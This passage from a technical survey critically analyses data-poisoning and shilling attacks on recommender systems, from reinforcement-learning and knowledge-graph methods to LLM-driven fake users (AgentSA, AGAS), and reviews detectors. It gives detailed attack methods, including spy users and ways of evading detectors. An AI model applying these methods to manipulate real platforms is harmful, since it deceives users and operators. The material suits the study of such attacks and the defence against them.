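where $\alpha$ is the step size. With $b=4$, the two trials give $2\times0.5=1$ and $(-2)\times(-0.5)=1$, so either one moves the policy towards *Alien* by the right amount. Longer profiles don't work out so neatly. The formula multiplies every click in a profile by the same reward, and only many trials can separate the clicks that helped from those that were merely present.

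### Q-learning

Q-learning estimates the value of actions instead of adjusting a policy directly. $Q(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and chooses the best actions from then on. After each action, the agent corrects its estimate:

$$Q(s,a)\ \leftarrow\ Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big]$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ is the new state. The term in brackets is the difference between a slightly better informed estimate and the old one. Under the $\epsilon$-greedy rule, the agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but with a small probability $\epsilon$ it picks one at random so that it keeps discovering alternatives.

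There are too many possible profiles to store a value for each in a table, so a deep Q-network (DQN) computes the values with a neural network, trained by minimizing the square of the bracketed term. The DQN stores past steps in a replay memory and trains on random samples of them, so one trial can contribute to many updates and the attack needs fewer trials. A second copy of the network, updated only occasionally, supplies $Q(s',a')$ so that the training target doesn't shift with every update.

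When a reward comes at the end of a profile, the agent must repeat the profile before the reward affects the values of the first clicks. Suppose the agent repeats a three-click profile that earns a reward of 6 after the last click, with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\gamma=1$. All values start at zero, and the agent updates them in the order of the clicks.

| Times completed | Value of first click | Value of second click | Value of third click |
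|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 4.13 | 5.63 |

The first click has no value until the third round. DRLAttack's profiles have 30 clicks by default, and with its discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 6 at the end is worth about 1.4 at the first click. Replay lets the attacker reuse a trial instead of repeating it, but the network still has to pass information about the reward back through 29 steps.

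### What a trial costs

An agent can try only a tiny fraction of the possible profiles and uses the rewards to choose which to try next. For an obscure target item, most of those rewards are zero.

An attacker who can't see other people's recommendations can keep spy users, accounts that exist only to read what the platform recommends to them. If the attacker has 30 representative spy users and the target item's true hit ratio is 1%, none of them will be recommended the item in 74% of trials. At a hit ratio of 2%, this still happens in 55% of trials. When the attacker directly compares two strategies with these hit ratios, about 40% of comparisons will therefore show no hits for either, giving no sign that one strategy doubles the item's audience.

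Each reward also requires a retrained recommender. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* estimates that retraining an online system once takes between a few hours and days. Ten thousand trials are not unusual in reinforcement learning, but they would take 3.4 years at three hours each and 27 years at one a day. In a simulation, the attacker can also delete the fake clicks after every trial. On a live platform, the clicks from failed trials stay in the data unless the attacker removes them, and using new accounts for each trial would soon exhaust any realistic budget.

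*Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) names low data efficiency and unstable learning as the weaknesses of reinforcement-learning attacks. Attackers have to use fewer resources on each trial or learn more from it.

### PoisonRec

*PoisonRec* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) is designed for platforms whose recommender the attacker can't inspect. Its agent injects fake behaviour, observes a reward available from outside, and improves its strategy. *Multi-agent Attacks for Black-box Social Recommendations* (2023) likewise describes PoisonRec as building profiles by querying the target system. According to Cheng and colleagues' comparison of attacks, PoisonRec works on implicit feedback, needs interaction data but not the model's type or parameters, and uses no surrogate. The comparison lists its success measure as RecNum, a count of recommendations, while most of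 the other attacks use the hit ratio.

Song and colleagues treat the sequence of fake clicks as a Markov decision process and reorganize the agent's choices with what they call a Biased Complete Binary Tree. The items sit at the ends of the branches, and the agent picks one by starting at the root and repeatedly going left or right. A flat policy for 16,384 items has to compute 16,384 scores before each click. Since $2^{14}=16{,}384$, a tree needs only 14 two-way choices. The probability of clicking an item is the product of the probabilities along its path:

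$$\pi(\text{item}\mid s)=\prod_{k=1}^{14}\pi(\text{turn}_k\mid s,\ \text{node}_k)$$

A catalogue of 12,101 items, such as that of Amazon's beauty store, would take 13 or 14 choices, depending on the item.

This saves computation but doesn't by itself reduce the number of trials. If every turn starts at even odds, each item has a probability of 1 in 16,384, the same as under a flat policy. The tree does change how one trial affects the probabilities of other items. Suppose a successful trial raises the probability of each of its 14 turns from 0.5 to 0.6. The item the agent clicked becomes about 12.8 times as likely. Its neighbour, which shares the first 13 turns, becomes 8.6 times as likely, although the agent has never tried it. An item on the other side of the root becomes a fifth less likely.

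The spreading helps only if neighbouring items have similar effects. Designers of recommender systems that learn by reinforcement had already met the same problem, because those systems also have to choose among thousands of items. *Large-scale Interactive Recommendation* (2018) clusters the items into a balanced tree, so that similar ones share most of their path. If the items were in random order, a successful click on a horror film would make the agent try an unrelated item next to it, such as a cookery programme.

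A tree can also favour particular items by placing them near the root. In the even tree above, an untrained agent making 400 clicks has a 2.4% chance of clicking a given target item at least once. If the target were attached directly to the root, half of the agent's clicks would be on the target, even before training. This greatly helps a push attack, because profiles that never click the target rarely promote it.

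Song and colleagues tested PoisonRec on eight recommendation algorithms and four real data sets, and report that it learned effective attacks on a variety of them. This breadth is its greatest strength, since the agent needs no new derivation for each type of model. But an experimenter can retrain a test system at any time, whereas the attack's usefulness to outsiders depends on how many rewards a real platform would let them collect.

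### LOKI learns in a simulator

LOKI, the attack in *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation*, trains its agent without interacting with the platform. It targets recommenders that predict a user's next choice from the order of their earlier choices. The attacker has every user's complete history but doesn't know the model or when the platform retrains it. This setting is grey-box by Zhao and colleagues' definitions, although the paper calls it black-box.

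The simulator combines recommenders trained on these histories, using the weighted vote mentioned earlier:

$$\text{score}(i)=-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_m\,\text{rank}_m(i)$$

where $M$ is the number of models and $w_m$ the weight of model $m$. With two models of equal weight 1, an item ranked 3rd and 10th scores $-6.5$ and loses to one ranked 5th and 6th, which scores $-5.5$. Ideally, the weights would make the simulator resemble the victim, but the attacker sets them by hand.

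Retraining all these models after every fake profile would still be slow, so LOKI estimates the result with influence functions, which the earlier section on gradients introduced. For a new fake record with loss $\ell$, the reward is roughly

$$-\frac1N\sum_m w_m\ \underset{u,t}{\text{mean}}\Big[\big(\nabla_\theta\hat r_{ut}\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell\Big]_m$$

The mean runs over the target users $u$ and target items $t$, and $N$ is the number of training examples. The sign is the opposite of the one in the earlier formula because the attacker adds a record instead of removing one. LOKI approximates the product of $H^{-1}$ and a vector without building the matrix $H^{-1}$, which would be enormous.

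Both difficulties with the reward largely disappear. A next-item model learns from examples of the form "after these items, the user chose that one", so each new click adds an example, and the agent gets a reward for it immediately. The reward is also a change in predicted scores, which, unlike a hit count, is rarely exactly zero. However, the agent now maximizes something like prediction shift, which can rise without bringing the target into any user's recommendation list.

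### Choosing groups of items

LOKI shrinks the action space more than a tree does. Its agent chooses a group of items, and an item is then picked at random from that group. One group holds the target items, and another holds the items the target users have already chosen. The attacker clusters the remaining items by features obtained from non-negative matrix factorization. With 50 clusters, for example, the agent would have 52 actions instead of 12,101.

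Training repeats these steps:

1. Feed the groups chosen so far to a recurrent neural network, which summarizes the sequence, and compute a Q-value for each group.
2. Choose a group by the $\epsilon$-greedy rule and draw an item from it at random.
3. Estimate the reward with influence functions and store the step in the replay memory.
4. Draw a stored step and use it to update the deep Q-network.

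The trained agent might learn the pattern "already chosen, already chosen, target". One fake account could then click a shampoo and a conditioner that the target users have bought, followed by the target item, while another could click a face cream and a lotion before the target. This varies the accounts without extra effort, but the agent can't learn that one particular shampoo works better than the rest of its group. The paper argues that an attack doesn't need such precision, though Fang and colleagues' gains from choosing individual fillers on Amazon's video store suggest that it can help.

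LOKI still depends on gradients even though it uses reinforcement learning. It needs no gradient from the victim, but its influence formula uses the first and second derivatives of every model in the simulator. An attacker who has those derivatives could instead compute $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\hat r_{ut}$ once, multiply it by the loss gradient of each candidate click, and choose the click with the best result. The paper doesn't compare LOKI with this simpler, greedy method, so we can't tell from its results how much the deep Q-network contributes.

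### One user in twenty

The experiments used the beauty store's 22,363 users and their 146,031 purchases and reviews, with 20 target items and 20 target users. The attack used about 671 fake accounts, equal to 3% of the number of real users, and each made 15 clicks. The measure was the display rate, the share of target users whose top ten recommendations contain the target items, averaged over the attack. On average, LOKI's display rate was more than eight times that of the best alternative.

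However, that display rate was only about 0.055 against FPMC, a victim recommender that combines matrix factorization with a model of which item tends to follow which. This is about one of the 20 target users, for an attack with 671 accounts. If the alternatives were also eight times weaker against FPMC, their display rate was roughly 0.007.

The two alternatives were also easy to beat. Both were hand-designed, one mixing the target items with random items and the other pairing them with popular ones. The paper leaves out gradient attacks on the ground that they require the victim's parameters, but an attacker who has all the users' histories can run them on a surrogate model, as Tang and colleagues did later that year.

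The paper also doesn't make clear whether the victim was unknown. It describes a "leave-one-out strategy", which suggests that the simulator excluded the victim's type of model, but then says that the simulator aggregated "all the methods". The tests are weak evidence of transfer if the simulator included the victim's type. The reported experiments have only two victims, FPMC and a matrix factorization trained with BPR, so excluding the victim's type would leave one model in the simulator, unless it contained others that the paper doesn't name. The abstract lists four victims and two data sets, but the results cover two victims and one data set.

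LOKI's advantage was larger on FPMC than on BPR. According to the paper, this is because a model that can learn more complicated patterns gives the attacker more patterns to plant. That is consistent with how the two models work, since FPMC uses the order of clicks, which BPR ignores. For BPR, all $15!$ possible orders of 15 different clicks, more than a trillion, are the same profile, so an agent that treats them as different has to learn the same thing many times.

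The reward may also be inaccurate, because influence functions are accurate for small changes to the data and the fake accounts add about 10,000 clicks, 7% of the real total. The evidence for stealth isn't strong either. The paper concludes that the operator wouldn't notice the attack because the distribution of profile lengths looks much the same before and after it. But the fake accounts are only 3% of the total, so they would hardly change the overall distribution whatever their lengths were. Their profiles have 15 actions each, while real users average 6.5.

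Training against a surrogate, a model that stands in for the real recommender, remains common. *Model-Agnostic Poisoning Attacks on Recommender Systems via PPO* (Agate, Lo Re and colleagues, 2025) trains its agent only against a surrogate. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that stabilizes learning by limiting how much one batch of trials can change the policy. With a typical limit of 20%, if an action had a probability of 10%, raising it past 12% in the same update does not improve the training objective any further. This keeps one lucky trial from dominating the policy, but the finished profiles still have to work on the real platform.

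### Rewards from spy users

DRLAttack has two versions. In the white-box one, the attacker can reproduce the recommender and read the lists of a sample of real users. Like LOKI, it uses a deep Q-network, but its actions are individual items, limited to those most similar to the target plus some ordinary ones. For click data, similarity is the overlap between two items' users, as in the item-based method described earlier. This works for items with some history, but an item that nobody has clicked has zero similarity to every other item. The attacker therefore gets no shortlist of similar items for a new product, which is the kind that most needs promotion.

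DRLAttack's network estimates separately how good a state is and how much better each action is than the average one. In training, DRLAttack replays surprising steps more often than routine ones, which suits a problem where most trials bring no reward and the network can learn a lot from a rare success.

With 3% fake accounts, profiles of 30 clicks and a neural form of matrix factorization as the victim, DRLAttack reached these hit ratios:

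| Data set | HR@10, popular targets | HR@10, niche targets |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| MovieLens 1M | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Last.fm | 3.0% | 1.8% |

The attack beat all three hand-designed attacks it was compared with, and on Last.fm's niche artists it did almost three times as well as the best of them. Last.fm has 1,892 users, so 1.8% is at most 34 people, and the attack used about 57 fake accounts.

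The black-box version relies on spy users. For each spy $i$, the attacker adds up

$$\text{hit}_i+\big(K-\text{position}_i\big)$$

where positions count from 0, and a target outside the list has position $K$. With $K=10$, a spy contributes 11 points if the target comes first, 2 if it comes last, and nothing if it is missing. The agent can therefore tell when a visible target moves up. It still gets no signal when the target climbs from rank 500 to rank 11, which is most of the way for an obscure item.

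In these tests, DRLAttack reached a hit ratio of 16% with 1% fake accounts against BPR, while the hand-designed attacks stayed at or below 7% even with 10%. It is surprising that the attack did so much better than in the white-box tests, where the attacker knows more. The two sets of tests attacked different recommenders, but they also measured success on different users. *DRLAttack* measured black-box success on 100 invented users, whose histories imitate those of 50 active and 50 inactive real ones. The attacker builds the spy accounts in the same way, so the agent trains on accounts very similar to those later used to measure its success, and the 16% may not carry over to real users.

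The spies also add to the number of accounts the attacker needs. On MovieLens 100K, 1% fake accounts amounts to nine, and the 30 spies bring the total to 39. More spies gave higher hit ratios, as expected, since they make the reward less noisy. But when the platform screened out accounts whose ratings strayed from the average, the attack's hit ratio fell little with few spies and sharply with 70. According to the paper, feedback from more spies leads the agent to produce more generic profiles, which the detector catches more easily.

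## Black-box attacks that draw on outside knowledge

An agent that treats items as arbitrary numbers has to learn by trial and error that people who like *Alien* may also like *The Shining*. An attacker can look this up, since other platforms have ratings of the same films and film databases list their directors, actors and genres. The search can then start from plausible profiles. If outside information narrows the choice of fillers from 3,532 films to 200, for instance, the number of possible sequences of 15 fillers falls by a factor of more than a billion billion.

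### Copying people from another platform

*Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) presents CopyAttack, which copies whole user profiles from a second platform instead of inventing them. The attacker opens an account on the victim platform and enters the ratings of a real user from the other platform. These ratings already reflect one person's taste, so the attacker doesn't need a GAN to imitate the links between them, or any ratings from the victim platform.

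The difficulty is choosing whom to copy. CopyAttack arranges the users of the second platform in a tree, much as PoisonRec does with items. It gives each user a matrix-factorization vector, divides the users into equally large groups with similar vectors, and keeps dividing until every end point holds one user. For $n$ users, the number of levels $d$ and the number of branches at each fork $c$ satisfy

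$$c^{d-1}<n\le c^d$$

For the 93,702 users of Flixster, a film site, a tree with three levels needs 46 branches at each fork. A small policy network at each fork gives the probability of every branch. Picking a user takes three choices among 46 branches, which requires 138 scores instead of 93,702.

The attack repeats these steps:

1. Close off every branch that leads only to people who have not rated the target item. Fan and colleagues call this masking.
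2. Follow the selection policy from the root of the tree to one user. Its networks take the target's vector and a summary of the users copied so far as input.
3. Let a second policy choose how much of that user's profile to keep, from 10% to 100%. The part it keeps is a window around the target. If the target is the fifth of ten items, keeping 50% leaves items three to seven.
4. Enter the shortened profile from a new account.
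5. After every three accounts, read the recommendations of 50 spy users. The share of spies who see the target in their top K is the reward for both policies.

The window keeps items that the person rated at around the same time. Fan and colleagues expected that selecting items at random would lose this order, and that selecting the items most similar to the target would look artificial.

### What the copied profiles achieved

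Fan and colleagues copied Flixster users into MovieLens 10M (19,267 users after filtering) and Netflix users into MovieLens 20M (38,087 users). The platforms in each pair shared more than 5,000 films. Fan and colleagues attacked PinSage, a neural network that computes a vector for each user and item from its neighbours in the interaction graph. The attacker could copy 30 profiles to promote a film with fewer than ten interactions, and they averaged the results over 50 such films.

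| Attack | HR@20, MovieLens 10M | Films per profile | HR@20, MovieLens 20M | Films per profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | | 4.6% | |
| Random users | 3.9% | 46 | 4.7% | 124 |
| Random users who rated the target, full profiles | 11.7% | 1,350 | 5.8% | 593 |
| The same, keeping 70% | 17.7% | 818 | 10.1% | 321 |
| CopyAttack without masking or shortening | 3.8% | 49 | 5.0% | 133 |
| CopyAttack without shortening | 8.6% | 1,280 | 6.6% | 496 |
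| CopyAttack without the tree | 19.4% | 705 | not finished in 48 hours | |
| CopyAttack | 26.0% | 695 | 27.0% | 255 |

Masking is necessary because a profile without the target item does nothing to promote it. The selection policy seems less useful. With full-length profiles, it did worse on MovieLens 10M than picking at random from users who had rated the target, and only slightly better on MovieLens 20M. CopyAttack has a clear lead only when it can also shorten the profiles.

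The hit ratios make CopyAttack look more effective than it was, because Fan and colleagues ranked the target against 100 randomly chosen films instead of the whole catalogue. A film ranked at random among these would reach the top 20 about 20% of the time, so CopyAttack lifted obscure films only to slightly better than an average position. Twentieth place out of about 100 corresponds to roughly 1,400th place among the 6,984 films of MovieLens 10M, which is too low for users to see. The stricter HR@5 rose from 2.2% to 4.2% on that dataset and from zero to 8.0% on MovieLens 20M.

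The copied profiles are real but unusually long. People who have rated an obscure film tend to have rated many others, and even the shortened profiles on MovieLens 10M average 695 films, compared with 23 for the average user there. The 30 accounts are 0.16% of the users but add almost 5% to the interactions. An operator could find them with the same check on profile length that would have caught Lam and Riedl's accounts in 2004.

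PinSage's parameters also stayed fixed during the attack, so the fake accounts influenced it only by becoming neighbours in the graph. Strictly speaking, this is not poisoning, and the attacker did not have to wait for the model to be retrained.

### When the catalogues don't overlap

CopyAttack can't promote a product that only the victim platform sells, or one so new that nobody elsewhere has rated it. *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data* introduces PC-Attack, which can. It trains a neural network on public data from an unrelated service, such as Yelp, to recognize how users and items typically connect, regardless of their identities. The attacker then collects data on the users and items around one popular item on the victim site, at most 10% of the site's data, and a list of people who chose the target. PC-Attack adjusts the vectors that represent these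 users and items to what they might look like after a successful attack. It then fills the fake profiles with items that the adjusted vectors associate with the target, plus some popular ones. It needs no queries or reinforcement learning.

With 50 fake accounts, PC-Attack had a higher HR@50 than all seven alternatives in 8 of 21 cases, even though the alternatives that learn from data were given all of it. But it sometimes did far worse than an alternative. On data from Amazon's tools store, for example, its HR@50 against one neural recommender was 20%, compared with 90% for the bandwagon attack. The comparison appears to contain an error, because the results for AUSH and the segmented attack are identical to the last digit in all 21 cases.

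### Finding related items in a knowledge graph

*Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2022) uses public facts about items instead of other people's ratings. A knowledge graph stores these facts as triples, such as (*Avatar*, director, James Cameron). Two films that share a director or actor are two links apart, so an attacker can use the graph to guess which films belong together in a profile, even without any ratings.

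Their attack, KGAttack, first turns the graph into vectors. For a true triple, the vector $p$ of the first entry plus the vector $r$ of the relation should land near the vector $q$ of the last entry. Training minimizes

$$\sum\big[\,d(p+r,\,q)+\xi-d(p'+r,\,q')\,\big]_+$$

where $d$ is a distance, $p'$ and $q'$ come from a false triple, and the brackets turn negative values into zero. The loss vanishes once every true triple fits better than its false counterpart by at least the margin $\xi$. A graph neural network then blends each item's vector with those of its neighbours, giving more weight to the more relevant ones, and a recurrent network condenses the profile so far into the state $s_t$.

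KGAttack builds each profile from the target outwards:

1. Choose an anchor, an item already in the profile. With probability $\epsilon$, a policy network makes the choice. Otherwise the anchor is the target.
2. Collect items within a few links of the anchor, 200 for films and 50 for books or musicians. These are the candidate pool.
3. Let a second policy network pick one item from the pool, and add it to the profile.
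4. Repeat until the profile is full, at 16 items for films and books.
5. After three profiles, inject them, read the lists of 50 spy users, and update the networks.

For a *Pirates of the Caribbean* sequel, the first pool would contain the earlier films in the series. Choosing one of those as the next anchor leads to films with other members of its cast. If the anchor were always the target, the profile could include only items close to the target.

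### Actor and critic

The two policy networks are the actors. A third network, the critic, predicts the reward that the attacker can expect from each state, $V_\omega(s_t)$, and trains by minimizing

$$L_{\text{critic}}=\sum_t\Big(\sum_{j=0}^{T-t}\gamma^{j}r_{t+j}-V_\omega(s_t)\Big)^2$$

The inner sum is the discounted reward that actually followed. The advantage $A_t$ measures how far this exceeded the critic's prediction, and the actors maximize the average of

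$$\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\psi,\,1+\psi)\,A_t\big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the new probability of the chosen action divided by the old one. This is the objective of proximal policy optimization, and $\psi$ is the limit mentioned in the previous section.

Suppose a profile of four choices earns a reward of 0.30 at the end, with $\gamma=0.9$. The discounted rewards for the four choices are 0.22, 0.24, 0.27 and 0.30. If the critic predicted 0.20 before the third choice, the advantage is $0.27-0.20=0.07$, and that choice becomes more likely. A single trial therefore provides a training signal for all four choices, whereas in the earlier Q-learning example the first click had no value until the third round.

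### Results against PoisonRec

Chen and colleagues allowed 75 fake accounts and targeted ten items with fewer than ten interactions each. They again ranked each target against 100 random items. The table gives HR@20 on PinSage, measured on 500 real users.

| Attack | MovieLens 1M | Book-Crossing | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 19.1% | 19.3% |
| Target and random items | 46.4% | 70.6% | 24.2% |
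| Target and random neighbours in the graph | 39.8% | 86.2% | 28.2% |
| PoisonRec | 61.0% | 93.0% | 44.2% |
| KGAttack | 67.2% | 93.4% | 45.2% |
| KGAttack without the pre-trained vectors | 59.8% | 92.8% | 42.2% |
| KGAttack without the graph neural network | 63.0% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| KGAttack without the candidate pool | 62.8% | 93.0% | 43.8% |
| KGAttack without the choice of anchor | 53.2% | 92.6% | 43.0% |

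The graph helped most when the attacker did no learning. Drawing random fillers from the target's neighbourhood instead of the whole catalogue raised the attack's success by 16 percentage points for books but lowered it by 7 for films. Once PoisonRec had learned from the spies' feedback, KGAttack's advantage over it was about one point or less on two of the three data sets.

The 6-point lead on MovieLens may be partly due to chance. When Chen and colleagues let the candidate pool extend one, two, three and four links from the anchor, HR@20 was 64.8%, 67.2%, 51.4% and 60.8%. They attribute the drop at longer distances to irrelevant items in the pool, but this wouldn't explain why HR@20 rose again at four links. If results can change by 9 points for no clear reason, a 6-point lead isn't reliable, especially as the main comparison uses the best of the four distances.

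Unlike Fan and colleagues, Chen and colleagues also tested attacks on two recommenders that retrained on the fake profiles. One used neural matrix factorization and the other used a knowledge graph. KGAttack beat nearly all the alternatives on both, and its use of the graph helped most against the second recommender, which learns from the same links.

The KGAttack paper does not compare its method with CopyAttack, arguing that attackers usually lack profiles from a second platform. The published hit ratios can't be used to tell which attack is stronger, because the two papers use different data and budgets.

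### What fifty spies can measure

CopyAttack gets ten rewards from its 30 accounts, and KGAttack gets 25 from its 75. Reinforcement learning commonly takes thousands of trials, and the main practical benefit of outside knowledge is that these attacks can work with far fewer.

The budgets may also be too small for much learning. CopyAttack's Flixster tree has 2,163 policy networks, and 30 selections pass through at most 61 of them. Unless the attacker can reset the victim and start again, as an experimenter can, most of the networks never receive feedback. Most of the attack's success would then come from masking and from grouping similar users.

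Each reward is also imprecise. With 50 spies and a true hit ratio of 26%, chance typically shifts the measured ratio up or down by about six percentage points.

Ranking the target against only 100 items also produces many hits for the spies that ranking it against the full catalogue would not. Chen and colleagues chose their spies from real users in the data, but an outsider would have to open 50 extra accounts, more than the 30 that CopyAttack uses for its copied profiles.

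### Language models as fake users

A large language model is trained on text about films, books and products, so it can supply outside knowledge without a second platform or a knowledge graph. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o-mini to simulate each fake user. *LLM Agent-based Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents the same attack under the name AgentSA.

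The model invents a person who would plausibly want the target item, and gives that person an age, an occupation, interests and rating habits. Acting as that person, it chooses among the items the platform displays, rates them and writes reviews. It can check the account's earlier ratings to stay consistent. Its reviews of other items mention qualities they share with the target, so that a recommender that uses review text will link those items to the target.

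This attack doesn't use reinforcement learning, and the model gets no feedback on whether the target has risen in anyone's list, so the attack relies entirely on the model's general knowledge. Gu and colleagues consider the regular feedback that reinforcement-learning attacks need "rarely available in practice".

They tested AgentSA on small samples of three Amazon stores, with 5% fake accounts and ten random targets. On two recommenders that use only ratings, it had the highest HR@10 in five of six cases. For car accessories, it reached 6.2% on non-negative matrix factorization, compared with 3.2% for the best hand-made attack. For books, it reached 18.91%, about the same as the segmented attack's 18.86%. For pet supplies, it reached 9.3%, below the segmented attack's 11.6%.

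Against recommenders that also read reviews, the attack again outperformed the alternatives in five of six cases, but its results were much lower. Its best result for books was 1.1%, or about 39 of 3,441 users, compared with 0.7% for the best alternative. This fell to 0.7% without the written reviews, and to 0.8% when the reviews didn't mention the target's qualities or when the fake users had random personalities.

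These comparisons are weaker than they look. All the rival attacks choose their ratings by hand-made rules, some with machine-written reviews added, so the tests don't show whether a language model beats a GAN or a trained policy. The attacks used the same number of accounts, but the number of ratings may have differed because each invented person decides how many items to rate. Gu and colleagues also don't report hit ratios from before the attack.

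### A coordinator for the whole group

AgentSA's fake users act independently. The earlier *Multi-agent Attacks for Black-box Social Recommendations* coordinates several agents, using reinforcement learning instead of language models. Its policies share one critic and generate fake users' item choices and friendships to make recommendations worse for everyone.

In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (September 2026), Nguyen, Pham and colleagues used a language model to coordinate a group of fake users. Their Agentic Group Attack System (AGAS) runs for up to 18 rounds. In each round, the coordinator decides whether the group should push the target, slow down or pause, and which accounts explore, behave like ordinary users, promote the target or do nothing. Other language-model agents, one for each account, choose the items and ratings.

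The coordinator's feedback includes the target's rank in the lists that the attacker's own accounts receive, the share of ratings that the platform appears to accept, and scores for how suspicious the accounts look. The coordinator stores this feedback in memory and uses it to adjust its plan, without changing any network's weights. Using the rank is doubtful because AGAS relies on it even while the target is far from the top K, where an ordinary account can't see it.

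Nguyen and colleagues gave every attack the same number of fake accounts, capped the total number of ratings for the language-model attacks, and retrained each victim from scratch. The table gives HR@10 for unpopular targets on matrix factorization trained with BPR. AgentAttack, another language-model attack, selects from profiles that older methods generated.

| Attack | MovieLens 100K | Amazon | Netflix |
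|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18% | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| AUSH | 1.06% | 0.33% | 0.42% |
| PoisonRec | 1.34% | 0.58% | 0.56% |
| AgentSA | 1.27% | 0.56% | 0.63% |
| AgentAttack | 1.36% | 0.57% | 0.61% |
| AGAS | 4.00% | 1.61% | 1.82% |

At equal budgets, a language model by itself performed about as well as PoisonRec's trained policy. AgentSA beat PoisonRec in eight of ten combinations of dataset and victim, but never by more than 0.2 percentage points. AGAS reached about three times the hit ratio of either.

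A second set of tests in the same paper, which varied the language model behind the attacks, casts doubt on that factor of three. With Claude Opus 4.5, the hit ratios were 3.4% for AgentSA, 3.5% for AgentAttack and 4.2% for AGAS. AGAS scored almost the same as in the MovieLens 100K tests, while the other two scored more than two and a half times as high as they did there. The two sets of tests may differ in data or victim recommender, but a lead of about a fifth may be closer to what coordination adds when all the attacks use an equally strong model.

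AGAS works better with a stronger language model. With Gemma 2 2B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, it reached 2.2%, a little over half of its result with Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 dates from late 2025, and stronger models have appeared since. AGAS takes about 24 minutes and tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) to bring a target into the top ten, whereas the GAN and reinforcement-learning attacks need hours of training.

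AGAS also did well against five detectors, though the figures are strange. On MovieLens 100K, one detector caught 92% of PoisonRec's fake accounts but only 35% of those from AGAS. In the AGAS test, it classified only 39% of all accounts correctly, and 36% of the accounts it flagged were fake. Under the usual definitions, these numbers imply that about half of the tested accounts were fake and that the detector flagged 58% of the real users, a higher rate than for the fake ones. In the attacks themselves, fake accounts made up at most 3% of users, and the detection results could be quite different at that level. Defenders have begun to build detectors specifically for language-model attacks, such as *TH-GNN* (2026).

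## Detecting fake profiles and making training harder to poison

Wang and colleagues divide defences into those that filter out fake profiles before training and those that change the training to limit the profiles' effect. Filtering is the older approach, and many of the attacks described so far were tested against some kind of filter in the papers that introduced them.

### What a detector measures

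The simplest detectors reduce each account to a few numbers, such as how many items it rated, how often it gave extreme ratings, and how far its ratings were from each item's average. A classifier then learns from labelled examples which combinations are suspicious. The t-test that Li and colleagues ran in 2016 used only one feature, the choice of items.

Labels are hard to get because few rating data sets record which accounts are fake. Researchers therefore usually assume that all existing accounts are real, inject fakes made with a known attack, and train detectors on the resulting data. Cheng and colleagues warn that these fakes may not resemble the ones platforms receive.

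Unsupervised detectors avoid this problem. Many look for accounts that are too similar to one another. Suppose 50 fake accounts each click the target and 29 fillers drawn from the 100 most popular items. On average, two of these accounts share about nine of their 30 items. Some pairs of real users overlap this much too, but in a group of 50 real users, all 1,225 pairs rarely would. PCA-VarSelect, a method from 2009, uses the covariances between users to find fakes. Other detectors link similar users in a graph and search it for tightly connected groups.

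CBS, from 2015, starts from a few labelled accounts and spreads suspicion through the ratings, so an account becomes suspicious if it rates the same items as known fakes. Graph neural networks can learn such patterns from an account's neighbours. Sequence models also use the order and timing of ratings, which can expose a group of accounts that all rate the same obscure product within a day.

### False alarms when fakes are rare

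A detector that catches 90% of fakes and flags only 5% of honest users sounds good. But on a platform with 10,000 accounts, 1% of them fake, it catches 90 fakes and flags 495 honest users, or 5.5 honest users for every fake. In general, this ratio is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,f}{\pi\,d}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of accounts that are fake, $d$ the share of fakes caught and $f$ the share of honest users flagged. If the attacker needs only a tenth as many accounts, the ratio rises to 55. To flag no more honest users than fakes at $\pi=1\%$, the detector would have to flag at most 0.9% of honest users. The detector in Huang and colleagues' tests flagged about 13%.

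Overall accuracy is misleading here, since a detector that never flags anyone is 99% accurate. Cheng and colleagues point out that deleting the flagged accounts also removes real ratings from data that are already sparse.

### A language model as auditor

Most detectors treat items as arbitrary numbers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SemanticShield*, also use the items' titles and descriptions, which can show that an account's choices make little sense together. Their method has two stages:

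1. Flag every account whose ratings are very similar to any other account's, and every account with a high share of unpopular items. Treat all others as real.
2. Give a language model the descriptions of each flagged account's items, along with background on how real users behave, and ask it to reason about whether the account is real.

The first version uses Llama-3-70B to score each account from 1 to 5 and treats those below 3 as fake. The second, SemanticShield itself, uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model writes several verdicts on each account, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Most of the reward depends on whether the verdict is correct, with a larger penalty for missing a fake than for flagging a real user.

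The extra penalty for missed fakes may have little effect. The training method normalizes rewards within each group of verdicts, usually by dividing them by their spread. All verdicts in a group concern the same account, so a larger penalty also increases the spread, and the division largely cancels it out.

### The same detector against different attacks

Li, Zhou and colleagues tested six detectors on data about films (MovieLens 1M), news articles and clothing. The next table covers two of their six attacks, PoisonRec, which uses reinforcement learning, and CLeaR, which uses bi-level optimization. GAGE and DGA-MFCA are graph-based detectors that look for groups of colluding accounts. Each cell lists the shares of fakes caught in the film, news and clothing data, in that order. The last column gives the range of false alarms across the six tests (two attacks on three datasets).

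| Detector | PoisonRec | CLeaR | Honest users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-VarSelect | 0%, 100%, 80% | 0%, 5%, 0% | 17–45% |
| CBS | 95%, 87%, 27% | 95%, 80%, 78% | 1.6–2.3% |
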